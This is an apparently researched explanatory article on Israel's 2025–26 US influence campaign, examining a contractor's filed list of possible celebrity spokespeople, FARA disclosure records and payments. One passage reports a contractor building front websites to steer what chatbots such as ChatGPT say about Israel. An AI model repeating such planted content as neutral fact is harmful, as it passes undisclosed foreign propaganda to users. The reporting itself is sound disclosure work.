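# Celebrity and influencer outreach in Israel's 2026 US image campaign

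## The campaign, its contractors and the records they must file

In 2025 and 2026 Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs paid several American marketing and public relations firms, mostly through an intermediary, to improve the country's image in the United States. The work is part of hasbara, Hebrew for "explanation" and the usual Israeli name for the state's public diplomacy. On 18 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had paid at least $50 million to US-based firms and had retained at least six of them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports*. At least three dozen people, many from the marketing industry, had newly registered as Israel's agents under American law.

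Celebrities take up very little of the Journal's report. A California firm called Show Faith by Works had drawn up a plan for reaching American Christians. According to Ynet's account of the Journal's findings, the plan named the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball star Steph Curry as examples of ideal spokespeople. There is no evidence that anyone approached the two men, although some headlines said the campaign had. Pratt's representative told the Journal that nobody had contacted him, and Curry's did not respond. The firm had said in October 2025 that it had contacted nobody on its list.

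### Why Israel was spending

Americans' views of Israel have worsened quickly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,507 adults in late March 2026, 60% had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier and 42% in 2022 (*Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans*). In May, Pew asked about the government and the people separately. *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (Alper and Silver, 2026) reports that 62% viewed the Israeli government unfavourably and 42% viewed the Israeli people unfavourably, up from 43% and 25% in 2022.

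Israeli officials worried most about losing support on the American right, which they had taken for granted. In the March survey, 57% of Republicans under 50 had an unfavourable view of Israel. In May, 75% of Republicans aged 65 and over viewed the Israeli government favourably, but only 28% of those under 30 did. White evangelical Protestants were the only religious group in which a majority (57%) still viewed that government favourably. This helps explain why the contracts focus heavily on young conservatives and churchgoers.

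Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told evangelical leaders in Palm Beach in late 2025 that Israel had fought a war on seven fronts, and that the eighth was for "the hearts and minds of people, especially young people in the West", and above all for American conservatives. *The Eighth Front*, a Quincy Institute paper on the campaign, takes its title from that talk. Israeli officials had already been using the phrase for some time, according to The Forward.

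In late 2024 the government set aside 545 million shekels, about $150 million, for public diplomacy, a sum that gave Project 545 its name. Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry, ran the programme. To design it, his team spent six weeks consulting some 800 people, including a lifestyle influencer, a fashion model and a comedian. The Jerusalem Post reported that lawmakers approved roughly $730 million for 2026, more than four times the 2024 sum. Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar had argued that the country should treat such spending "like investing in jets, bombs and missile interceptors".

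The $730 million budget covers work worldwide, including the American campaign. The 2025 money was spent largely on international advertising, with $50 million going to Google, YouTube, X and the ad network Outbrain, and on hosting foreign delegations, for about $40 million. Contracts with American influencers and their managers are small compared with either amount.

Israel's allies defended the effort to the Journal, saying that Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement run their own influence campaigns and that Israel has to counter them. Netanyahu made a similar case on CBS's *60 Minutes* in May 2026, when he blamed bot farms controlled by foreign governments and said that the fall in American support tracked the rise of social media almost perfectly. The allies have a point at least about precedent, since Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have each spent more than Israel over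 the past ten years on influence work that US law required their agents to disclose.

The sharpest recent criticism came from Vice President JD Vance. Shortly before the Journal's report, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Israel's campaign was trying to undermine American negotiations to end the war in Iran, which the United States and Israel had begun together in early 2026. He said some Israeli officials wanted "to keep the war going on indefinitely". Time magazine had just reported that one of Israel's contractors ran a campaign denouncing the ceasefire with Iran. Vance objected to a foreign government trying to turn American opinion against a policy his own government was then pursuing, rather than to image-making in general.

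Scholars of public diplomacy mostly doubt that the money will achieve much. Ilan Manor of Ben-Gurion University told The Jerusalem Post that Israel has the skill and infrastructure, but "people don't believe the state anymore". Unfavourable views of Israel rose by seven points in the first year of heavy spending, but this is weak evidence that the campaign failed, because a war with Iran began the same year and nobody knows what the figures would have been without the campaign. Shayovich himself wrote in December 2025 that nine months was never long enough to fundamentally change public opinion.

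### From the Foreign Ministry to the contractors

Most of the money for the American contractors passes through Havas, an advertising group based in France. Its work for Israel began with tourism advertising. Havas Media Group USA (2018) declared Israel's Ministry of Tourism as a client, through Lapam, the state's advertising agency. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz has since reported that Havas has received more than $100 million from Israel. Quincy counts seven firms that Havas has hired for Israeli work since 2024 and that have registered in the United States. A Havas employee told Quincy anonymously that Israel needed a middleman with a big network of creative agencies and media contacts.

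Many of the firms at the end of this chain were new. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) found three that were formed that summer, all with contracts through Havas. Show Faith by Works was to reach evangelical Christians in the western states under a plan it priced at just over $3 million. It sent its first invoice to Havas's Frankfurt office. Bridges Partners ran the Esther Project, a programme of paid influencers with a budget of up to $900,000. Davis Media NY, which belongs to the founder of a popular Instagram page, took on work that included managing influencers. The Jerusalem Post has since described $1 million in work orders for Piro, a New York media company that Havas's German arm hired on Lapam's behalf.

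By far the largest contract belongs to Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) reported that the contract started at $6 million and rose to $9 million in December 2025. Quincy now puts it at $46.5 million over a year, and the Journal put it at more than $45 million. It therefore accounts for most of the $50 million in the Journal's report, but the names of Pratt and Curry did not come from it. Clock Tower X and Show Faith by Works share a client and an intermediary, but they registered separately, nine days apart in September 2025, and do different work. A sentence such as "Israel's $45 million campaign wanted Chris Pratt" conflates the two.

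Clock Tower X spent part of its money on millions of text messages to Americans. Software from a company called Sparkfire wrote the messages, which were sent under names such as Emma or John from a group called Friends for Peace. Sparkfire says that human staff take part in the conversations. Clock Tower X also built websites, including Allyvia.org on the US-Israel alliance, in the hope that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude would draw on them when people asked about Israel. The contract calls for "framing results on GPT conversations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, and Parscale confirmed to the paper that he was using front websites. Chatbots have at times linked to the sites. Parscale's team said in April 2026 that it was having success but declined to give any data.

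### What the Foreign Agents Registration Act makes public

Nearly everything above about contracts and sums is public because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, or FARA. The Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and report what they do. Political work includes trying to sway any section of the American public on US policy or a foreign state's interests, so even a firm that only hands out brochures at churches may have to register. A registered foreign agent is a person or firm that has disclosed such work to the government, and the term does not imply spying.

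For decades Israel had little need of agents registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the best-known pro-Israel lobby, does not register because, it says, Americans fund it and no foreign government directs it. A leaked 2018 legal memo shows that Israeli officials worried registration would damage the reputation of American groups that took Israel's money. But between September 2025 and June 2026, Israel hired more firms under FARA than in the previous two years combined, by the Quincy Institute's count, and each new firm opened a public file.

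The U.S. Department of Justice's file on Show Faith by Works contains an example of every main form. The earliest is the registration statement of 27 September 2025, which identifies the firm and puts it on the register. The contract exhibit, filed the same day, names the client and describes the work, and is usually the most informative document. The form's instructions, as they appear in a June 2026 exhibit from Clock Tower X (2026), require a copy of every written agreement and the terms of any oral one.

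A firm without a formal contract must instead file the correspondence behind the deal, including any proposal the client adopted. Show Faith by Works had no formal contract, so it filed its whole pitch, including budget sheets and a slide listing possible celebrity spokespeople. If the firm had signed an ordinary contract with a paragraph on "Christian outreach", the public might never have seen the names. The list is good evidence of what the firm had in mind when it sought the work, but not of what happened next.

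Individuals who work on a foreign account file a short-form registration. Nine people did so for Show Faith by Works between September 2025 and January 2026, and neither Pratt nor Curry is among them. That fits what Pratt's representative said, but it doesn't show whether either of them received an offer, because someone who turned one down would have nothing to register.

Every six months a registered firm must also file a supplemental statement of its activities, income and payments. These statements show where the money went after it reached the contractor. For example, The Intercept (2026) used them to establish that Parscale had passed just under $5 million to a firm run by Mike Shields, a longtime ally, for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. Show Faith by Works filed its statement on 1 May 2026.

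The last record is the FARA label, a sentence that must appear on material that an agent distributes for a foreign government. A postcard of the Judean Desert from Show Faith By Works (2026) has a verse from Deuteronomy and, below it, a notice that the firm distributes the card for the Israeli Foreign Ministry. An Allyvia.org page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February has a similar notice at the bottom. The label is the only one of these records that the public is likely to see, and it works better on a postcard than online, because a chatbot may repeat a web page's text without the notice. An anonymous lawyer who specialises in FARA told Quincy's magazine *Responsible Statecraft* that the text messages should have carried the label too.

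### What the filings leave out

FARA filings contain what registrants choose to report, up to six months after the event. A phone call to an actor's agent or a private message to an athlete could easily go unrecorded, particularly if nothing came of it. The lack of a record therefore doesn't prove that a contractor never contacted a given celebrity, nor is it fair to treat it as a sign that one did.

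Payments become harder to follow with each step away from Israel. A supplemental statement shows that Parscale paid Shields's firm, but that firm does not have to publish an equivalent list of the people it paid unless it registers itself. Descriptions of payments can also be very vague. One Israeli contractor reported paying $4,500 for "strategic marketing promotion" to a company owned by two evangelical influencers, without specifying whether the money bought any posts. The influencers in the Esther Project have not registered individually, and Bridges Partners has not disclosed their names. It is disputed whether the law required either the registration or the disclosure.

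Havas's role as intermediary makes the Israeli client harder to identify. Asked on the exhibit which officials it deals with, Davis Media NY (2025) answered "N/A, conducted through Havas", while Show Faith by Works named Shayovich. Clock Tower X's June exhibit gives its foreign principal, the legal term for the client, as Havas Media Network, although the U.S. Department of Justice index lists the client as the State of Israel via Havas's German company. A search of the register for the Foreign Ministry alone would miss the largest of these contracts. Money that Israel spends at home, such as on a visiting influencer's hotel, may appear only in Israeli procurement records, if at all.

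The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US policy towards Israel, has done much of the work of piecing these records together. The Journal quoted one of its researchers, Nick Cleveland-Stout, for the estimate that Israel will outspend every other country on disclosed influence work in 2026, so press reports and Quincy's papers are not always independent. Quincy also takes sides. It attributes Israel's unpopularity to Israeli policy, and in November 2025 it and the campaign group Public Citizen jointly wrote to ask the Justice Department to make Bridges Partners name its influencers.

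None of this makes the paper's figures wrong, and anyone can check those it takes from filings. Its larger claims need more care. The subtitle refers to a "$1 billion influence campaign", and the summary says that Israel has spent more than that since October 2023, but the list of findings says only that Israel has "likely" done so. By the paper's own figures, most of the billion seems to be the budget for 2026, which had not ended when Quincy published, and the total covers Israel's public diplomacy worldwide. FARA filings document a little over $100 million of it in the United States since 2023.

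## Chris Pratt, Steph Curry and the list of possible spokespeople

One slide in the exhibit that Show Faith by Works filed on 27 September 2025 lists eight people under the heading "Possible Christian Celebrity Spokespeople": the actors Chris Pratt and Jon Voight, the basketball player Stephen Curry, the baseball pitcher Clayton Kershaw, the former football and baseball player Tim Tebow, and the pastors Mark Driscoll, Rick Warren and Greg Laurie. It also lists two groups without naming anyone, "Young Female Christian College Athletes and influencers" and "Additional Big name Pastors" (Show Faith by Works, 2025).

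JTA's *Israel to spend up to $4.1M to bolster support among Christians*, which the Jewish news agency published the week after the filing, lists Pratt and Tebow along with the actors Mel Gibson and Mark Wahlberg and the televangelist Joel Osteen. The last three are not among the eight names in the slide's text, and JTA's report is the only evidence for them. Its reporter may have recognised them in photographs on the slide, but JTA doesn't explain in the article where the names came from.

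Ynet's account of the Journal's report describes Pratt and Curry as "ideal" spokespeople, but the slide's heading describes them only as "possible". The word "ideal" does appear in the exhibit, in an "ideal additional budget" of $835,000 for extras such as a second touring trailer.

The exhibit contains two slide decks, a pitch about aims and messages and one titled "Detailed budget sheet and planning document". The celebrity slide is in the second, just after the organisation chart. An invoice in the same exhibit, dated 25 August 2025, refers to an attached proposal, so the firm had probably written much of this material at least a month before it registered.

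The firm did not mention celebrities when it described its planned work in its own words on the official form. It listed a mobile museum, online advertising, teams that would reach out to churches and pastors, and "possibly even Christian social media influencers", and added that some of this was "still undecided and fluid". If the firm had already started talks with a film star, it might have been expected to say so here, since the signatories declare under penalty of perjury that the form is accurate. But the omission is only weak evidence that talks had not started, because the whole planning deck was attached.

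### Why the firm wanted well-known Christians

Nearly every entry on the slide gives the person's religion and job. Curry is listed as a "Christian Basketball Player" and Voight as a "Christian Actor". The firm didn't explain individual choices, but the rest of the plan makes it fairly clear that it wanted people to hear about Israel from someone like themselves. Pastors would record training videos for other pastors, women would speak to women, a youth pastor would write the lessons for young people, and native speakers would address congregations that worship in Spanish or other languages. A famous believer could reach churchgoers of every kind, including those who would ignore a message from a foreign ministry.

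The plan's stated aim was to "combat low American Evangelical Christian approval" of Israel, an odd description of evangelicals in general. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel wants to hire Chris Pratt and Steph Curry*, the October 2025 article that first made the slide widely known, cited a Pew poll from that July in which 72% of white evangelical Protestants had a favourable opinion of Israel. The problem was among the young: the same article cited a 2021 poll by the Barna Group, a firm that surveys American Christians, in which support for Israel among evangelicals aged 18 to 29 had dropped from 75% to 34%. Athletes and young influencers make sense as a response to that drop, but Voight, who was 86, and a retired pastor make less sense.

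Geography may have played a part too. The firm planned to work in California, Nevada, Arizona and Colorado. Curry and Kershaw had spent their professional careers with Californian teams, and the plan's long list of target churches includes Saddleback, which Warren founded, and Harvest Christian Fellowship, which Laurie leads. The firm estimated its audience in the four states at 3.9 million people. It expected between 117,000 and 234,000 of them to attend an event, sign a pledge card or otherwise agree to take part, and it needed pastors to cooperate for that to happen. A well-known spokesperson could have helped persuade the pastors as well as their congregations.

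### What they were to do, and for how much

The exhibit describes the celebrities' role in two short passages. In a staff list, an employee's duties include working with "top-tier Hollywood talent" to book Christian celebrities and athletes "to deliver pro-israel Messaging", and the budget has a line for endorsements and events with athletes and celebrities. The plan doesn't specify how many appearances anyone would make, or whether an endorsement meant a video, a social media post or a speech at a church. The firm also proposed to shoot "sympathetic TV style" commercials, but didn't link them to anyone on the slide.

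The pitch deck did not assign anyone a script, but it has two lists of messages, headed "Pro-Israel" and "Anti-Palestinian State". The first includes Israel's place in the New Testament and its protection of Christians, which an actor might have been comfortable talking about, and a proposal to question the two-state solution. The second includes claims that Palestinian goals are "not land-focused, but genocidal" and that Palestinians elect Hamas's leaders. Responsible Statecraft pointed out that Gaza last held an election in 2006. Any spokesperson would have lent their name to a campaign that included both lists, whichever messages they delivered themselves.

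The budget lists no fee for any individual. Endorsements and events are a single item in a $550,000 "specialist" budget that also covers a custom-built trailer and merchandise. The prices of the three items are on a separate page, in the order $175,000, $350,000 and $25,000. If they follow the order of the items, endorsements and events account for $350,000, or about 11% of the $3.26 million the firm requested.

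That is not much money for people this famous. Split equally among the eight people named on the slide, it comes to less than $44,000 each, and the same budget line also had to cover events. The firm may have hoped that some would speak out of conviction for little or nothing, or expected to recruit only one or two of them. The filing does not support a claim that Israel offered Pratt or Curry a particular sum.

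The plan as filed also names no candidate to book the celebrities, though it names candidates for several other posts. The job seems to belong to a "specialist purchasing coordinator" with a salary of $50,000, whom the organisation chart calls the "Specialist Hollywood Purchasing Coordinator". This person was also supposed to use Hollywood connections to get the trailer built.

The firm budgeted $75,000 for a "VIP Coordinator and Op-Ed Influencer" who would contact "big name pastors and evangelical influencers", encourage them to write opinion articles and ask for access to their churches. Next to this post it wrote "Possibly Rick Warren Ally". It also planned to send its travelling team to the Harvest festival in Anaheim, an event associated with Laurie. The pastors were probably easier to reach than the film stars because of the founder's background. According to JTA, Chad Schnitger, who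 founded the firm, is a prominent Christian conservative activist who leads the California chapter of the Faith & Freedom Coalition, a political advocacy group, and is a managing partner at a political consultancy in Riverside.

### The evidence on whether anyone made contact

When Responsible Statecraft asked in October 2025, Schnitger replied by email that the firm had so far contacted none of the celebrities in the slide deck. He called the deck an early planning document and said nothing in it was "set in stone". He added that the firm had made some changes since its first pitch but did not respond when the magazine asked what they were.

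Schnitger had an obvious reason to play the list down, since it was drawing unwelcome attention to a project he had hoped to unveil later. But he was also the person most likely to know, and any of the eight could easily have contradicted him, though no one is on record as having done so. The main limit of his answer is that it dates from October 2025, and the firm kept working for the Foreign Ministry for months afterwards.

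When the magazine also asked whether Voight had received an offer, his publicist, Siri Garber, wrote, "Not that I know of." She added that it was about time Israel's side began to fight pro-Palestinian propaganda, and that it should pick people who appeal to millennials and to Generation Alpha, the children born since about 2010. Asked whether Voight would consider such a request, she answered, "No idea."

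Some people have cited Garber's reply as evidence of enthusiasm in Voight's camp. Garber herself seems to have liked the idea of a campaign, but her reply isn't evidence of Voight's own view. On whether anyone contacted Voight, it is slightly weaker evidence than a denial, because a publicist may not hear about every call to a client, but it is consistent with what Schnitger said.

JTA, which had read the same filing, said it was unclear whether the firm had contacted anyone and described the names as "aspirational targets rather than confirmed partners". This is a sensible reading of the slide, but it adds no new evidence, since JTA reported no answers from the celebrities or from Schnitger on whether there had been any contact.

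The firm's next official report, Show Faith by Works' *Supplemental Statement* (2026), covers the six months to 31 March 2026 and itemises seven political contacts. All seven are emails answering journalists, from outlets such as Christianity Today and the Houston Chronicle, and none involves an actor, athlete, agent or publicist. The list is evidently incomplete, though, because it omits Schnitger's email to Responsible Statecraft from the same period. The firm could also have left out a call to a talent agency.

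The statement also lists four people who began work on the account between October 2025 and January 2026: a consultant, a messaging consultant, a writer and a design contractor. None of those titles suggests a job booking Hollywood celebrities. For the materials it had distributed, the firm ticked the box for pamphlets and other publications and left the boxes for television, film and social media blank. It also reported giving away nothing of value other than money on the ministry's behalf. If accurate, that would rule out free travel or gifts to a celebrity in those six months.

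Show Faith by Works did find a presenter who was not famous, a Bible teacher called Matt Davis. He hosts *An Eight-Week Journey into God's Land* (2026), a Bible study that the firm filed in March and that carries the FARA label naming the Foreign Ministry. A Matthew Davis, almost certainly the same man, had filed a short-form registration in December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice index. Davis took the kind of role envisioned for celebrities on the slide, and his part in the work is easy to find in the public file.

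In July 2026, the Journal asked representatives of Pratt and Curry, the two best-known people on the slide, about contact. Pratt's representative said that nobody had ever contacted him, according to Ynet. Curry's did not respond. For Pratt, there are now statements from both sides of the supposed approach, and his representative's covers the whole period up to July 2026. For Curry, there is still only Schnitger's statement. Public figures' representatives ignore many press inquiries, so the silence shouldn't be taken as a hint either way.

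Schnitger also gave the Journal a new answer, writing that the group had "since gone in a different direction" and had put most of the budget into a mobile museum with custom video displays. In the part that Ynet quotes, he did not repeat that the firm had contacted nobody. The simplest explanation is that the firm dropped the idea before anyone acted on it. It could also have tried a few celebrities after October 2025, got nowhere and given up, but nothing on record supports that, and Pratt's representative contradicts it in his case.

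The "different direction" was also a smaller change than the phrase suggests. In the description on its September 2025 form, the firm listed a mobile museum as the first specific project, before the advertising and the influencers. The firm seems to have kept one large part of its original plan and dropped the celebrity part.

The only public replies from the possible spokespeople or their representatives came from Garber and Pratt's representative. Neither Responsible Statecraft nor Ynet reported a response from Tebow, Kershaw or any of the three pastors.

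### How a list became an approach

The first shift came with Responsible Statecraft's headline, "Israel wants to hire Chris Pratt and Steph Curry", which presented an option in a contractor's slide deck as something the Israeli government wanted. The article itself is more careful, calling the names "potential" spokespeople and including Schnitger's denial, but many people see only a headline.

The headline is partly defensible. The Foreign Ministry's side had agreed to the work and paid a first instalment of about $326,000, and the proposal included a budget line for celebrity endorsements. It is reasonable to infer that Israel was willing to fund spokespeople of this sort. But the filing contains no sign that an Israeli official chose Pratt or Curry, approved the list or even discussed it. "Israeli contractor suggested Pratt and Curry" would have been an accurate headline.

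The wording became stronger in July 2026. Ynet's English article reports that the firm "planned to approach influential people" and includes the denial from Pratt's representative, but its description in search results describes Israel as approaching the two men. The title of the Hebrew version, *סמסים מ-AI ב-45 מיליון דולר* (2026), refers to AI text messages and the $45 million contract. Its subheading mentions details about the recruitment of influencers, then quotes the words "Chris Pratt and Steph Curry – ideal". A reader who stopped there would reasonably conclude that Israel was recruiting both.

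Little of this seems to be the fault of the Journal's reporters, Maggie Severns, Josh Dawsey and Natalie Andrews. The Israeli business daily Globes republished their article in Hebrew as *הניסוי הישראלי לשינוי דעת הקהל בארה"ב שמוערך ב־50 מיליון דולר* (2026), a headline about a $50 million Israeli experiment in changing American opinion. The subheading mentioned influencers, Trump associates and AI-written messages, but neither Pratt nor Curry. The Jerusalem Post left them out of its headline too. By then the slide had been in the public file for almost ten months. On this point, the Journal added an answer from Pratt's side and a second one from Schnitger, both of which made an approach look less likely.

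A separate mistake was to attach the list to the wrong programme. The New Arab's *Israel funds AI, church and VR propaganda campaigns to rebuild US support* (2025), a summary of a Haaretz investigation, describes Bridges Partners' Esther Project and then, in the same paragraph, reports that draft proposals listed Pratt, Voight, Tebow and Curry as possible backers. The list belongs to Show Faith by Works, a different firm with its own registration.

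The two firms are easy to confuse because they registered within days of each other, had the same client and were paid through Havas. Both also planned to use influencers, and Responsible Statecraft had compared their plans to do so. But the error matters because Bridges Partners had a budget for paying people per post and set out to recruit a group of them. A reader who believes Pratt was on its list will think he was much closer to a paid deal than he was. It isn't clear whether the mistake began with Haaretz or in the retelling. The New Arab also says Show Faith by Works projected a reach of eight million worshippers and four million Christian students, but the firm's own total, including students, was 3.9 million.

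The same article reports the Foreign Ministry's response to Haaretz. The ministry denied paying influencers or running geofencing operations, which use a phone's location to target advertisements, and called the reporting "an organised and false disinformation campaign". It said its work centred on physical and digital exhibitions about the attacks of 7 October 2023 and on countering disinformation. The ministry didn't address the celebrities in the reply as The New Arab reports it. Its emphasis on exhibitions fits what Schnitger told the Journal eight months later.

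### Named, contacted, offered terms, accepted

Separating four stages clears up much of the confusion. A person is *named* when a contractor writes their name in a plan, and *contacted* when someone from the campaign gets in touch, directly or through an agent. The third stage is an *offer of terms*, a proposal that the person do particular work in return for money or some other benefit, and the fourth is *acceptance*.

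The firm could list Pratt without any involvement on his part. The same is true of the several hundred churches in the exhibit that the firm hoped to target. *Registered Israeli foreign agent has its eye on three churches in Redding*, published by the local northern California news site Shasta Scout, reports on three of them. Representatives of two, Bethel and Pathway, said they had played no part in the decision to include them.

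Contact and declined offers can easily go unrecorded, but acceptance is harder to hide, partly because spokespeople appear in public. Experts on foreign lobbying told Responsible Statecraft that influencers the firm sponsored would probably have to register and acknowledge Israel's sponsorship in their posts, and the same seems to apply to actors and athletes. We can therefore be more confident that nobody on the slide accepted than that nobody was contacted.

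| Person | Named | Contacted | Offered terms or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Pratt | On the slide | No, according to Schnitger (October 2025) and Pratt's representative (July 2026) | No evidence |
| Stephen Curry | On the slide | No, according to Schnitger (October 2025); Curry's representative did not respond | No evidence |
| Jon Voight | On the slide | No, according to Schnitger (October 2025) | No evidence; his publicist knew of no offer |
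| Tim Tebow, Clayton Kershaw | On the slide | No, according to Schnitger (October 2025) | No evidence |
| Mark Driscoll, Rick Warren, Greg Laurie | On the slide | Probably not as spokespeople, going by Schnitger's statement (October 2025) | No evidence |
| Mel Gibson, Mark Wahlberg, Joel Osteen | By JTA; not in the slide's text | No specific statement | No evidence |

Schnitger's denial was about the celebrities in the deck, and it isn't obvious that he counted the pastors, Warren and Laurie, as celebrities, although the slide lists them as such. The firm also planned to send a package of materials to every church in its four states. If one reached a church led by a pastor on the slide, the firm would in a sense have contacted that pastor, but not about becoming a spokesperson.

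Contact with the slide's two unnamed groups is even harder to rule out. A student athlete with a modest following would have cost much less than Curry and been easier to reach, and contacting one would probably have attracted no press attention. Schnitger's statement was about the people mentioned in the deck, so it doesn't establish whether the firm contacted anyone who fitted those two descriptions.

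## What Show Faith by Works paid for instead

News reports value the firm's work at either $3.2 million or $4.1 million, and both figures come from the same page of its September 2025 exhibit. Show Faith by Works requested $3,258,961 and listed another $835,000 of options in case the ministry would pay for more. The options were a second touring trailer with staff ($400,000), packages of materials for churches in Texas, Utah and Wyoming ($285,000), and digital advertising in more states ($150,000). With all of them, the total is $4,093,961. That is why JTA wrote of "up to" $4.1 million, while FOX 10 Phoenix's *How this $3.2 million Israeli campaign will digitally target Arizona Christians* put the cost at no less than $3.2 million.

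Israel had paid less than either sum by the spring of 2026. Show Faith by Works had planned to send Havas ten invoices of about $326,000 each, the last on 26 December 2025. In its supplemental statement for the six months to 31 March 2026, the firm reported receiving $2,313,791.50, or roughly seven of the ten instalments. The first payment listed, dated 27 September, may be the same $325,881 that the firm had already reported receiving on 18 September. If it was a separate payment, the total was about $2.64 million, which was still behind schedule.

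### Why the spending total is probably double the real one

The firm also reported spending $3,333,191.86 in those six months, about $1 million more than it received. The total is almost certainly a clerical error, because each payment appears twice with the same date, recipient and amount, from $190,000 for the trailer's builder to a $64.45 taxi fare in New York. Counted once, the payments add up to $1,666,595.93, exactly half the stated total.

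On that reading, the firm had about $647,000 left at the end of March, which makes sense because it had received $651,777 three weeks earlier. The apparent overspending is therefore no reason to suspect a second, undisclosed source of money. Even the lower total could be slightly too high, because the firm listed both individual purchases and payments to its credit card company and may have counted some purchases twice.

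These are the main payments, each counted once:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Graystone Public Affairs | Payroll and staffing | About $481,000 |
| Griggs Home Service | Trailer and equipment | $351,499 |
| Matt Davis | Contractor; host of the Bible study | $112,641 |
| Holtzman Vogel and Dhillon Law Group | Legal services | $65,560 |
| Uncharted Adventures | Israel tour | $50,695 |
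| Chad Schnitger | Pay | $50,000 |
| U.S. Bank | Credit card payments | $49,642 |
| Barbara Peil | Contractor; writer | $40,000 |
| Signature Coins | Promotional items | $19,684 |
| Samy's Camera | Camera equipment | $11,521 |
| Oculus | Virtual reality subscriptions | $265 |

Nobody on the firm's celebrity slide is among the payees. A large fee for one of them would also be hard to hide in the payroll, because no payroll transfer to Graystone, a consultancy named on the cover of the planning deck, was larger than $39,000.

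But the payments can't show whether the firm contacted anyone, because calling an agent who says no costs nothing. The firm didn't name the people Graystone paid or itemise what its card payments covered. It had also spent another $66,044 on unnamed "multiple" recipients in the nine days before it registered. Anything it paid after 31 March belongs in the next statement, which was due around the end of October 2026. In August, the U.S. Department of Justice index had nothing from the firm later than 15 June.

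### The museum

Show Faith by Works called the museum the "Mobile 10/7 Experience" in the September plan. It wanted Hollywood set artists to design a trailer with a large tent beside it. The trailer would visit churches on Sundays and Christian colleges on weekdays. Visitors would put on virtual reality headsets, walk through a recreation of the Nova music festival, which Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, and watch Israeli soldiers explain how hard it is to fight among civilians.

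The firm did build a trailer, and paid the builder $351,499. The plan seems to allow $175,000 for the trailer and $350,000 for celebrity endorsements and events, so the firm may have moved the endorsement money into the trailer. But it is uncertain which amount belongs to which item. The plan may instead have allowed $350,000 for the trailer and only $175,000 for endorsements and events.

By the end of March, the builder had received about 21% of what the firm had spent, which is hard to reconcile with Schnitger's later statement that most of the budget went into the museum. He could still be right if he was counting the staff who worked on the museum, or money spent after March. The firm reported very little spending that was clearly on virtual reality, although its many purchases of "office supplies/equipment" from Amazon and Best Buy could include headsets.

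By June the museum had been renamed "The Israel Experience", which no longer refers to the attacks. The postcards, handouts and posters that Show Faith by Works (2026) filed that month are mostly about the Bible and the land. One handout covers why God chose Israel and what Zionism really means, and another promotes group trips. Visitors also receive a commemorative coin, which probably explains the payments to Signature Coins. The tone is much gentler than that of the September deck, which listed "Anti-Palestinian State" messages.

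The campaign's posters did quote some famous people, including the boxer Floyd Mayweather, the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Barack Obama, Martin Luther King Jr. and the comedian Bob Hope. Being quoted does not mean that a person endorsed the campaign, and King and Hope died long before it began.

There is little reliable evidence of where the trailer has been. The blog Insight to Incite reported, in *Israel's Religious Interference Propaganda Targeting Evangelical Parking Lots*, that a 41-foot trailer was visiting churches in California, Nevada, Arizona and Colorado. The blog strongly opposes the campaign and gives the cost as $10 million in one sentence and $4 million in the next, so I would not rely on its details. The handouts are written for people who have just walked through the exhibit, which suggests that it was open, or about to open, by June.

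### The Bible study and the labels

The firm's other main product was the eight-week Bible study that Matt Davis hosts. Davis received $65,000 in January and most of the rest in March. He received far more than each person on the celebrity slide would have from an equal split of the endorsement budget, though some of the money may have covered production costs. Barbara Peil, who registered as a writer, received two payments of $20,000.

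The Israel tour was probably a trip to film the study. The firm bought camera equipment in December and early January, paid for fuel and a hotel in Israel in mid-January, and advertised the study as including more than 20 videos made there. It didn't name the travellers. Other organisations ran the free trips for pastors and influencers.

The study and the museum both use the name "Hear from us". In the study, Show Faith by Works describes Hear from us as a fellowship of pastors, professors, Bible teachers and ministry leaders, and adds, "This is not a political movement." In the supplemental statement, the firm answered yes when asked whether it had engaged in political activity for the Foreign Ministry. The legal definition of political activity is broad, so the two claims don't quite contradict each other, but they would give a churchgoer very different impressions.

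This makes the FARA label important. It appears on the study, postcards, handouts and posters, and the firm told the Justice Department that it had labelled everything it distributed. The firm seems to have complied with the law, at least on its printed material. But a reader who skips the label will find little else to indicate that a foreign government paid for the study.

### Pastors and influencers

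Show Faith by Works proposed to pay a range of pastors to record three- to five-minute messages that churches could play during morning announcements. The firm wanted versions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Russian, and separate messages for Black churches. It also planned a podcast with prominent Christian leaders.

Only small parts of this appear in the payments. Justin Kowalski, a pastor whom the plan suggested for a $50,000 job writing lessons, received $7,500 for "podcast consulting". Tye McClain, probably the "Pastor Tye" whom the plan suggested as a guest speaker, also received $7,500 and stopped working on the account on 31 March. The firm bought recording equipment and subscribed to two online recording services, so it was at least preparing to make podcasts or videos. Other pastors may have received stipends through the payroll.

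The packages for churches were to contain maps, a flash drive of videos, advice on arranging trips to Israel and perhaps a small gift such as olive oil. The firm had promised a package to "EVERY church" and counted about 33,600 evangelical churches in the four states, but it planned to print and mail only some 5,000. That mailing doesn't seem to have gone out by March. The firm reported no bulk postage and paid less than $2,000 to the two printing companies on its list.

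Show Faith by Works wanted to sponsor pro-Israel messages from Christian influencers with large followings among young believers, and to buy spots on Christian podcasts. It set no price for either. The firm reported no payment for a sponsored post or podcast, and none of its named payees is described as an influencer. It had probably dropped this part of the plan or not started it, although the pooled payments could include a few small fees.

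### Advertising to phones in churches

The most controversial part of the plan was geofencing, in which an advertiser draws a virtual boundary around a place and software uses GPS, Wi-Fi or mobile data to trigger a marketing action when a device crosses it (Colorado Times Recorder, 2025). Show Faith by Works proposed to geofence every major church and all Christian colleges in the four states during worship times, then "track attendees and continue to target with ads" after the service.

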